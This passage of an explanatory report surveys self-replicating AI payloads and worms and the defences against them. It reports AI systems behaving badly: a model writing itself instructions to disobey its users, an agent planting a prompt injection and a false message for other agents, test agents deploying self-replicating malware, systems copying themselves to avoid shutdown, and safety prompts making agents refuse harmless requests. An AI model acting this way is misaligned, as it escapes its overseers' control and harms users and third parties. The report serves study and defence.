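The backup copies come closer to replication. The agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they copied pages under names at the end of the alphabet. At least one agent also told the others where to look if a page disappeared. The deletions favored pages that agents thought worth copying, a simple form of selection. But the agents were preserving information they needed for their task, and nobody has shown that reading a backup led other agents to make further copies.

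Tips may also have spread through several agents in succession. The agents passed answers from one group to the next, and an agent that learned something from the wiki could have posted it again in its own words. Confirming this would require knowing what each agent had read before it wrote. Von Arx and her colleagues had only the posts and acknowledged gaps in their understanding, but it might be possible to settle the question with OpenAI's own records.

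Nobody has explained how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison raises the possibility, which OpenAI could confirm, that training may have taught them to go there. If agents that used the wiki did better on their tasks, training could have made later versions of the model more likely to visit it, even if no message had told them to. Training would then have selected for the habit and spread it through updates to the model's weights.

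Within days, independent researchers had found similar activity on more websites, of which Fortune (2026) counted twelve. These findings show that the incident was larger but don't add evidence of copying. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unsanctioned message board in a separate incident in July, and 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. A shared board can therefore draw agents into harmful activity even if no message replicates.

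### Payloads that models write unprompted

Unlike the agents on DseWiki, which wrote to one another, some OpenAI models wrote instructions to themselves in their compaction summaries. In one case from OpenAI's September 2026 report, which Willison quotes, a model was adding a feature to some software when its context filled up. It summarised its work as usual, then added a passage telling itself to take on a freer character that owed no obedience to its users or any company.

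The new instructions reached the model's next context, but it went back to programming without mentioning them. OpenAI saw no change in its behaviour, and a later summary left them out.

OpenAI observed this behaviour extremely rarely, and in a separate training run from the one that produced its released Astra model. The text didn't spread, and the case is interesting mainly because no attacker was involved and nobody had asked for the text. Models can evidently produce candidate payloads by accident, much as random programs occasionally turn out to copy themselves.

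Agents have also aimed payloads at outside parties. In late July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during a hacking test, and one of them mistook an unrelated software project for part of the task. Willison recounts that it hid a prompt injection for other coding agents in the project's public bug list and left a false message for the next AI agent to read. The institute reported that the agents' attacks on outside targets failed. The injection was an attempt to take over other agents, but there is no indication that it included instructions to copy it.

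### The worms that did spread

In September 2025, a worm known as Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm, a public registry where programmers download ready-made pieces of JavaScript software called packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm stole their login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of other packages the developer maintained. Anyone who installed one of those could be infected in turn. The American cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages that month, and a second wave followed in November.

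This is confirmed spread over several hops. The registry records which account published each version and when, so investigators can follow an infection from one developer's packages to another's. Moltbook has no comparable record. Its archive contains posts but not what each agent read or saved.

Shai-Hulud, however, is ordinary malware. It copies itself through code that runs when someone installs a package, and it doesn't need a language model to follow instructions in a text. Later strains also targeted AI coding tools, but they still spread through conventional code and stolen credentials.

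Developers' computers and shared packages provide enough contact for a worm to travel far, and Moltbook gave AI payloads many readers. In the cases on record, the payloads failed at the next step, which was getting a second agent to copy the text accurately enough for a third to do the same.

### Did Anthropic find AI worms?

Anthropic published a report on self-replicating AI on 12 October 2026, but it had not discovered worms already at large. CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* describes a forecast that small models might be only "months away" from being able to copy themselves across internet-connected televisions, ovens and vacuum cleaners. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026), published by the technology site Tech.co, says that the report "identified" a new threat, which could give the impression that Anthropic had found such worms in circulation.

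Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) says that the evidence came from controlled experiments on cheap Android TV boxes and that the research did not demonstrate a fully autonomous worm in the wild. Mousicos describes a program split across 15 of these boxes, each contributing a little computing power. Splitting a model this way helps because one box may be too weak to run it alone.

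Such a worm would also differ from a self-replicating prompt because it would carry a model and use it to find and set up new devices, so each copy could act on its own once it ran. Mousicos traces the threat to Anthropic's report, but researchers had already built an AI worm, Morris II, in 2024.

SecurityWeek's headline *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* could also be misread as reporting an incident outside testing. The article describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of a Claude model had to convert the same software to different programming languages. With their goals in conflict, the agents used self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic says it designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had seen in real deployments, but the reported malware appeared in the test. Like the self-replicating injections that OpenAI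 found in simulated tasks, these results show what models can do under test conditions.

### Would anyone notice?

The negative result from Moltbook is somewhat informative because the site was public, many people were trying to manipulate its agents, and researchers could search the archive. But most agents work in places that outsiders can't search, such as company inboxes, shared documents and private code.

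In July 2026, Håkon Måløy demonstrated that hidden instructions in a document could lead Microsoft's Copilot for Word to copy them into a new document that drew on the first. The new document could then pass them on in the same way, even if the original was gone. Willison reports that Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before publication, but that no measure yet covers this whole class of attack. Måløy's worm was a demonstration, but if something similar spread through a company's files, only the company or Microsoft could trace it.

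Spread through people is no easier to follow, and nobody has traced a chatbot persona from one user to the next over several hops.

The public record also depends on what AI companies choose to disclose. OpenAI knew about its agents' activity on DseWiki but didn't announce it, explaining later that it had historically treated misaligned behaviour as a research matter. Outside researchers published the messages more than two months after the main activity ended, although all of it had taken place on public websites.

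## How dangerous is a replicator that has no agency?

The 2017 computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya had no more agency than a prompt that a chatbot repeats. *Agency* here means the ability to pursue an aim by changing course when circumstances change, and both worms could only run the code their makers had given them. Yet Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Nobody has confirmed an AI payload spreading through several agents outside a test, let alone doing damage on that scale, but the two worms show that a replicator can do that much damage without a goal.

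### The case for limited danger

A payload without agency can't wait for a better moment, notice that someone is studying it, or change tactics when it meets a defence. WannaCry stopped spreading after seven hours because its code contained an accidental kill switch. The copies already in circulation couldn't remove the switch, though a human attacker could have released a version without it.

Such a payload also depends on its hosts staying the same. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) points out that earlier worms exploited a fixed set of flaws, so patching them was enough to interrupt the worms. AI payloads have proved at least as fragile. A one-paragraph warning stopped all four action payloads in the mind-virus experiments, and Spiral Personas declined when OpenAI retired the model that most of them came from.

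Papadopoulos and colleagues give further reasons to think that mind viruses are a limited threat for now. Breeding one for a particular purpose is expensive, may fail, and may produce something that works on only a few models. A virus that gets a model to do serious harm must also *jailbreak* it, or get past its safety training, so developers' existing work against jailbreaks also helps against mind viruses.

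An attacker rarely needs self-replication. Agents that work together often share a computer, so taking over one agent can be enough to reach everything on that computer. On a site like Moltbook, where any post can reach any agent, flooding the site with automated posts may be easier than writing one that other agents will repost.

This last argument depends on how agents are connected. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect it to weaken as companies make more use of specialised agents with different permissions. If only one agent can make payments and it accepts messages only from the company's other agents, an outside attacker may have to go through them to reach it.

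### The case for serious danger

A replicator can do harm without any intent, and far more harm than its designer wanted. NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it did severe damage worldwide. Halstead and Righetti estimate that with modest changes to their code, worms like NotPetya could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. They present such figures as rough guides because the evidence on past damage is fragmentary.

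Hosts can also be slow to change. A patch for the flaw that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited had been available for months, but many organisations had not installed it. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) reports that WannaCry infected more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries. AI agents have a similar weakness, because upgrading the model leaves the agent's persistent files in place. A payload in those files keeps working if the new model also follows it.

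Nobody can deter a payload, so the law can only deter people from releasing one. That doesn't help after the release, as Morris found. Deterrence also doesn't work on everyone. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Halstead and Righetti say that period ended because better security made such attacks much harder.

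Cleaning up is difficult because any hosts still infected can reinfect the others. Suppose a payload with an *R* of 2.5 has infected 10,000 agents in a large network, and operators reset 99% of them. The 100 they missed would lead to about 9,800 new infections at the fifth hop, nearly as many as before the clean-up. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore expect that operators would have to reset most infected agents at once, unless they had a "vaccine" such as the warning. Immunizing agents works at much lower coverage than resetting them, because at the same *R*, protecting 60% of agents is enough to stop growth.

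Selection can also produce wording that works without anyone understanding why, as it did when payloads changed over 20 hops. But the language models that altered the text could also read it, so the selection was not quite blind. Changes from a language model are probably useful more often than random mutations, so payloads may adapt faster than the comparison with biology suggests.

For AI payloads, the case for limited danger currently has better evidence. WannaCry and NotPetya show how much damage a replicator without goals can do, but they spread between machines that shared a software flaw and could not refuse to run the code. Language models differ from one another, and some refuse to follow malicious instructions. The precedent is most relevant where many companies run the same model with the same software and permissions.

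### What agency adds

One way to judge how much the lack of agency limits a replicator is to compare it with systems that can plan their own copying. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of 32 such systems at Fudan University. Each combined a language model with software that let it use a command line. The researchers told each system to copy itself to another device but did not explain how. A trial counted as a success only if the copy ran separately from the original and could do the same things.

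Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at self-replication, with ten trials per system. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion weights to 70% at 123 billion. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had previously concluded from their own tests that their models posed little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues mainly used models with downloadable weights, because a copied agent that relies on a company's server stops working when the company shuts the server down.

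The task was easier than "self-replication" may suggest. The systems had access to the target device, and everything ran inside isolated software containers. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a post on LessWrong, criticised an earlier Fudan paper that tested only two models. It noted statistical gaps and argued that the replication was little more than copying and running files from a command line. The criticism about copying files largely applies to the later study too.

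Pan and colleagues also report runs in which a system learned during an unrelated task that people intended to shut it down, then copied itself without being told to. This is much closer to what people fear from AI agents. But the researchers constructed the scenario, and a few successful runs show only that such behaviour is possible.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder task, in which agents had to break into deliberately vulnerable machines before installing a model on them. Two of Alibaba's open Qwen models succeeded in 6% to 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, up from 6% for Opus 4, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, up from 0% for GPT-5.

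The 81% is the rate at which Opus installed a Qwen model, not a copy of itself. The Qwen model would have to attack the next machine with its own abilities, so the rate would probably be much lower after the first step. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI getting out of control.

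#### A worm that adapts to each target

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm that copies itself across a network. It uses an open-weight model to examine each machine, choose an attack and try another if the first fails. The researchers withheld important details of how the worm works and left out features that would have helped it hide.

The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. Without human help, it took control of 23.1 machines on average and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. (The paper describes the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 is 70% of the 33 machines and 73.8% of the 31.3 vulnerabilities the worm correctly identified.) Some runs reached seven generations of copies.

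Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model was trained. The worm could use public information about these flaws, and it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm with a fixed set of attacks could not have done this. In Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, the computer scientist David Lie says that older worms could only follow their designers' instructions, while this one can learn.

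In *Import AI 467*, Clark multiplies the success rates of the separate steps and estimates that about 37% of the worm's full attacks worked. The worm still took over most of the network because other copies retried machines where earlier attacks had failed. Repeated attempts also made fixed payloads more likely to succeed in AgentWorm, but there the agent received much the same text each time, whereas copies of this worm could try different approaches.

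The test conditions strongly favoured the worm:

- Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw.
- The network had no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall.
- Every machine could reach every other machine.
- The researchers supplied special tools for the copying step, at which the model kept making mistakes.

The worm's model also ran on hardware shared between the experiments. In separate tests, the worm set up its own model on captured hardware in 22 of 32 attempts.

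Outside experts disagreed about how far this applies to real networks. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who thought that companies' monitoring and access controls could dramatically change the outcome. Dan Lahav, who runs a company specialising in AI threats, told the New York Times that AI systems tend to be "unpredictable and clumsy", which can trigger security defences. Gary McGraw, another security expert, was more alarmed, because a freely available model had proved good enough to run a worm.

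Agency also slowed the worm, which needed about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. WannaCry had done its damage within seven hours. O'Reilly adds that a worm using its own model has to move very large files, which defenders can detect, though this will become less of an obstacle as models shrink. An adaptive worm is therefore slower, larger and more conspicuous than a fixed one, but harder to stop with any single patch, whereas a fixed worm fails once people patch the flaws it exploits.

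#### Agency in the making of a worm

AI can make a worm more dangerous even if no model travels with it, because an attacker can use AI to build a fixed worm that spreads quickly and has no agency. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to another WannaCry is finding a way to take over widely used software without any action by its users. They asked a small group of security experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to find such a method within three months.

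The median estimate of the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled under that assumption. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. These answers came from 17 to 21 people per round and predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which has much stronger hacking abilities. Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative.

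### Payloads that borrow their host's abilities

An AI payload usually falls between a fixed worm and an adaptive one. The text has no abilities of its own, so what it can do depends on the agent carrying it. In the coding team, for example, the AI-supremacy payload started in an agent that could only send messages, then spread to agents that could edit files and run commands.

A host can also argue for the payload. In one exchange published by Papadopoulos and colleagues, an agent carrying the cryptocurrency advertisement openly told a new agent about it and asked whether it wanted to see the full text. The new agent was interested but said it would refuse anything deceptive towards outsiders. The carrier could respond to that objection, as a fixed text could not. It said that the task involved only the agent's own files, and admitted that the text used pressure. The new agent then saved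 the payload, with a note saying it was passing the text on by choice.

The same abilities can also hinder a payload. When one payload contained an instruction to run a script from an unknown source, some agents inspected the script first, so fewer carried out the instruction exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused such payloads altogether.

How dangerous a payload is depends on how readily hosts adopt it and on what they can do. Suppose a new model is half as likely to adopt a payload, but its owner gives it permissions that let it do four times as much damage. The expected damage from each contact doubles. But if halving the adoption rate also lowers *R* from 1.6 to 0.8, an outbreak will stay small, whereas before it could have spread through the whole network. More capable hosts make a payload more dangerous overall only if their resistance doesn't improve enough to offset the extra damage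 they can do.

Nobody knows whether AI agents will improve faster at persuading one another than at resisting persuasion. If they do, the same kind of self-propagating text will spread more easily and do more harm when it reaches an agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider it crucial to find out how agents' ability to persuade one another changes as models improve.

### Can selection produce bad outcomes on its own?

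Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between AI systems could harm people even if nobody intends it. He applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to AI systems: they vary, new versions inherit much from old ones, and companies and armies keep the versions that help them compete. Hendrycks expects this pressure to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power, because they would tend to spread at the expense of more restrained ones. He calls these traits "selfish" in Dawkins's sense, so the argument doesn't require a system to want its own survival.

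*The Selfish Machine?* (2024), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, probably gives the strongest reply. They argue that AI development looks more like the domestication of animals than like evolution in the wild. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and often prefer docile ones. Developers can likewise favour obedient models, even in a ruthless market, if that is what customers want. But Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

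Their reply works well for models that a company tests before release, as long as people select for the right things. Users may prefer flattery, for example, and when researchers kept training a model to favour its own latest answers, its mystical enthusiasm grew with each round. The reply is weaker for text that passes between agents, because nobody chooses which copies survive. Still, selection there favours copying, and so far it has produced instructions to copy word for word and a watered-down ideology, not a drive for power.

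Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, makes the second argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). A *robust agent-agnostic process* leads to much the same outcome whichever agents carry it out, because others replace any that drop out. In one of Critch's stories, companies hand more and more of their management to AI and increasingly trade with one another instead of serving people. The economy becomes too fast and complicated for anyone to regulate, and it eventually uses up resources that people need to survive. Stopping one company doesn't help, because its competitors take its place.

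Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that such stories seem to depend on AI systems that fail to serve the people they work for. If every owner's AI did what its owner wanted, the owners would learn about the danger and could use their AIs to help prevent it. A company that serves people could also compete as hard as any other and pass the proceeds on to them. This is a serious objection to the most extreme version of the story, but it is less convincing when each owner understands the problem and would lose out by stopping alone, as when fishing fleets deplete a sea.

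After Hu and colleagues removed the original cheater, the cheating persisted on hard problems. This is a small example of such a process, because no single agent kept it going. But it also gives some support to Christiano's side, because the agents were breaking rules they should have followed.

### How the four kinds compare

The four kinds of AI artifact differ in how fast they spread, how exactly hosts copy them, whether anyone can undo the spread, and how much harm they could do. The entries for speed and worst harm are rough judgements, not measurements:

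| Artifact | Speed | Fidelity | Reversibility | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating prompts | Seconds to hours per hop, depending on how often assistants read messages | Exact if software or the model quotes the whole text | Fairly good: developers can patch the application and delete stored copies | Data theft or destruction at many organisations using the same assistant |
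| Payloads carried by agents | Minutes to days per hop | From word for word to little more than the urge to pass something on | Poor once widespread, unless operators can immunise agents | Sabotage by many agents with broad permissions at once |
| Phrases, personas and traits in people and training data | Days between users, months or more between models | High for fixed phrases, lower for personas and hidden traits | Mixed: developers can filter data they recognise, but people and trained models keep what they have learned | Harm to vulnerable users, or a hidden harmful trait in several later models |
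| Leaked weights | Hours to days for each download | Exact | Practically none | Permanent public access to a model with dangerous abilities |

Payloads carried by agents have the widest range of possible effects, from a harmless custom to destroyed files, because the effects depend so much on the host. Text in training data spreads slowly enough for people to intervene, but they have little reason to if the trait it spreads is hidden.

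These kinds can combine. The Toronto worm used a model that anyone can download, so no company could refuse its requests or switch it off. If a much more capable model leaked, the file would still have no agency, but anyone with the necessary hardware could build a similar worm around it.

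## Which security measures contain them?

Companies protect model weights mainly by controlling how data leaves their servers, and developers can filter training data. Prompts and payloads carried by agents need different measures, which can act when the text enters a model's context, when the model would otherwise follow it, when an agent saves it, or when the agent sends it on. Other measures protect a population of agents as a whole, even if some agents remain vulnerable.

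### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The simplest measure at entry is to mark untrusted text. The software labels an email or web page as outside material, or encodes it distinctively, so that the model can detect where it begins and ends. Some systems also repeat the user's request after the outside text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that such methods are easy to add to existing agents but don't guarantee protection, because they depend on the model following the labels.

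Filters that try to recognise prompt injections can also miss them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One malicious email, written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, succeeded in half of the tests against ChatGPT.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents outside text from choosing the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's proposal to split an agent into two models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request but no outside text, and writes a program listing the steps, which ordinary software runs. The *quarantined* model reads the outside text and extracts what the program needs, but has no tools.

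Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. A command hidden in the notes can't add a second recipient, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything read the notes. However, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an injection can still change a value the program uses, such as the summary's text. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and can check these labels before every action.

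The labels are important against self-replication because a payload can sometimes spread without a new action. If the quarantined model copies the payload into the summary, the program will send it to the colleague as planned. A rule about who may receive text from the notes could stop this, but somebody has to set it.

#### When agents pass text to one another

Agents that each use CaMeL can still infect one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three such agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants, and hid a prompt injection in the applicant database. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted, but included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent took the whole request as an instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

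Multi-CaMeL separates instructions from data whenever one agent calls another. The called agent's privileged model receives only the instructions, and the software rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. Its developers tested it with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

Two older models account for most of the 12.9%. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none succeeded on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much CaMeL adds to a strong model. CaMeL's main advantage is that it fixes the possible actions in advance, so they stay the same even if an attack succeeds against the quarantined model.

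This protection makes agents less useful, partly because the privileged model has to plan how to handle results it hasn't seen. On a set of professional tasks divided among several agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

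Other tests found larger drawbacks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 under the paper's own defence. The adaptation may have hurt CaMeL's performance. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on a typical task with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent.

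### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore injections. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

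On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of general ability, and the improvement did not come from refusing legitimate requests. The main drawback was that training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind.

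These figures are limited evidence of protection against worms. A direct injection usually comes in the user's own message, while a self-replicating payload arrives indirectly, in an email or a file. OpenAI reports over 97% accuracy on several tests of indirect injection, but doesn't report a sixfold improvement on them. The 0.05% figure also measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training examples, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

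*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

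Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so a real attacker with less information would probably succeed less often. But the rates also depend on the attackers' skill. When OpenAI recreated the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. A model that human attackers rarely break can therefore still have weaknesses that a trained attacker will find. The competition did not include GPT-5.6, so its results don't contradict OpenAI's claim of improvement.

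Participants found successful attacks at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, with no sign that they were running out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues also note that defences tested only against fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who adapt.

### Protecting what an agent saves

An agent that resists most injections may still save one eventually. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes a defence that doesn't require the model to recognise the payload. It aims to prevent the sequence in which an agent writes untrusted text to a file, later loads it into its context, and then does something that could spread or carry out the payload.

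The simplest part of the defence is to *seal* the files that define the agent's identity and rules, so that the owner can change them through a signed update but the agent can't. Each time the agent starts, an integrity check can compare each file's hash with the hash of the version the owner approved. This detects any change, but it doesn't show whether the approved version was safe.

A rough calculation suggests that sealing SOUL.md could prevent an epidemic. In the virus chain, agents that had saved an action payload outside SOUL.md passed it on only 17% of the time. With five contacts per agent, that gives a reproduction number of 0.85, below the 1 needed for sustained spread. This assumes that agents unable to edit SOUL.md would behave like those that chose other files, which may be optimistic because they might save the payload in another file that loads at every start.

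Sealing every file would prevent agents from learning anything between sessions, so the defence puts new notes in a store of candidates that the agent doesn't load automatically. Ordinary software promotes a note to trusted memory only if it has an approved format, source, scope and expiry date, and carries no more authority than the rules allow. A customer's preferred delivery day might qualify, but a free-form instruction to contact other agents would not. The restriction also excludes many useful notes that don't fit a fixed format.

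For other files, the software tracks where the text came from. It marks a file as *tainted* if an outsider supplied it or if the agent wrote it after reading untrusted text. The agent can't load a tainted file while it can take risky actions, such as messaging other agents or changing permissions. A separate program may still examine the file but may return only a limited result, such as an error code.

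An agent often has to read new emails or web pages, so the software allows this and then restricts what the agent can do. The agent can still summarise or classify what it has read. It needs approval, or a fresh context without the untrusted text, to send a message or change its trusted memory.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proves that no payload can complete the full sequence if the software controls every relevant file access and risky action and never loses its labels. These conditions are hard to meet for an agent with a command line, because it may be able to reach files directly. A person who approves a harmful message can also let a payload through.

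The researchers tested the defence on one agent framework, where it stopped every attack they had demonstrated. They report no disruption to legitimate work, but haven't yet published measurements of the delay the defence causes. It could considerably hinder agents that work in teams, because it also treats messages from other agents as untrusted. An agent that reads another agent's question might need approval to answer it.

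### Checking what goes out

A self-replicating prompt has to appear in the host's output, which gives defenders another chance to find it. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presents a detector alongside the worm Morris II. After the assistant writes an email, the detector measures how much the text overlaps with each email in the assistant's context. A small statistical model classifies the closest match, and if it is suspicious, the detector warns the user before the email goes out. This adds little delay because it doesn't require another language model.

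The detector looked almost perfect on data like its training data. It caught every worm while raising a false alarm on 1.5% of ordinary emails, or about one in 66. It was less reliable on unfamiliar material:

| Test material | Worms caught at the default setting | False alarms at the default setting | False alarms when set to catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
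| New methods of getting past safety training | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| New harmful task (phishing) | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Emails from a different archive | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At the default setting, a user whose assistant writes 40 emails a day would get about one false alarm a day on familiar material and five on the other archive. Catching the last few worms would require flagging so many ordinary emails that users would probably start ignoring the warnings.

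How much a detector's missed infections matter depends on how fast the worm spreads. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the later conference version of the work, reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days. A detector must stop more than 95% of infections to bring that average below one. If it stops 98.8%, the average falls to 0.24 and the worm dies out. If it stops 93.6%, the average is still about 1.3, so the worm keeps spreading, though far more slowly.

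Cohen and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers trying to evade it. A payload that still works after being paraphrased, or one that spreads as a short link, would leave less overlap to detect. Overlap detectors are therefore better suited to self-replicating prompts than to the mind viruses that agents retell in their own words.

#### Asking a person

Human approval can catch a copied message however the payload got into it. OpenAI uses approval selectively in ChatGPT. If the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action. OpenAI compares this to a shop that limits the refunds a customer-service worker can give, because some customers will lie convincingly.

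Selective approval interrupts people less often, but this version checks for leaks of information, so a payload that carries no private data might not trigger it. Requiring approval for every outgoing message would cover that case too, but would use up much of the time the assistant saves. People can also miss a payload, since attackers can hide text with characters that don't appear on the screen.

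Under Meta's Rule of Two (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three powers within a session unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. The three powers are processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world.

The rule is easy to apply and protects well against data theft, which usually needs all three. But a payload can replicate with only two. An agent that reads public posts and writes replies complies with the rule because it has no private data, yet it could still copy a payload from one post to the next. The defence in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* is stricter because it restricts sending after any untrusted input.

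### Protecting the population

Operators can also limit a payload's reach by letting agents message only the colleagues they need for their work. The payload then needs more hops to reach the whole team, and many mind viruses failed when they needed a second hop. This helps less if every message goes through the same coordinating agent, because that agent becomes a hub.

Separation can also have side effects. *architecture matters for multi agent security*, a post on LessWrong, describes tests of how easily people could misuse teams of agents with different structures. The safest structure in one environment was the riskiest in another. The tests concerned harmful requests rather than spreading payloads, but they suggest operators should test a new structure before relying on it.

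Using a mixture of models limits the spread of a payload that works on only some of them. Dziemian and colleagues retried successful attacks from the competition on other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded on nine models. A mixture therefore helps most against weak attacks, and an attacker who can beat the most resistant model may be able to infect much of a mixed population.

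#### Vaccines and their cost

Warnings can act like vaccines. A one-paragraph warning stopped the action payloads used by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Protecting enough agents can end an outbreak even if others remain susceptible. But an agent that distrusts other agents may also refuse their reasonable requests.

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, gave one agent a malicious instruction, and recorded whether the team caused an explosion. They ran 36 simulations for each combination of five OpenAI models and five conditions. They separately measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless instructions.

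Some agents received a general safety instruction. Others received a *vaccine*, a false memory of safely handling a different malicious request. Passive vaccines taught the agent only to refuse, while active vaccines also taught it to oppose the spread, for example by warning colleagues.

| Protection | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless instructions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
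| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Instructions made the teams safer but much less cooperative. In the most extreme case, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o avoided every explosion with the active instruction, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. Vaccines had almost no effect on cooperation. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) concludes that vaccines beat instructions on both security and helpfulness. The active vaccine's averages support this, although its lead in security is small enough to be due to chance. The passive vaccine was less protective than either instruction.

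The results also varied by model. GPT-3.5 caused more explosions with safety instructions than without them, and the passive vaccine did not help GPT-4o mini. Peigné and colleagues used only 12 malicious prompts and one kind of harm, and they measured teamwork crudely, by whether agents accepted odd requests. Their main finding still matters for the warning against mind viruses because that warning is also an instruction. A company should check how often such a warning makes agents refuse legitimate work before giving it to all of them.

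#### Cleaning all hosts together

Any infected agent that operators miss can restart the spread, so it would help to pause messages between agents before cleaning them all at once. Operators could then restore start-up files from approved copies, add a warning and reconnect the agents.

Operators also have to remove copies stored outside the agents. Resetting an email assistant does little good if the payload is still in the mailbox, and an agent with a clean SOUL.md can pick up the payload again from a shared document or an add-on. A full clean-up therefore requires records of what each agent read and where it wrote afterwards. The labels that track untrusted text could provide some of these records. During the clean-up, the agents' work pauses, and operators lose any legitimate notes they can't separate from infected ones.

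### One email assistant, layer by layer

Suppose a stranger emails a company a self-replicating prompt, and the company's AI assistant retrieves the email while writing to a supplier on an employee's behalf. As with the Morris II worm, an unprotected assistant would copy the prompt into its message, and the supplier's assistant would then store it.

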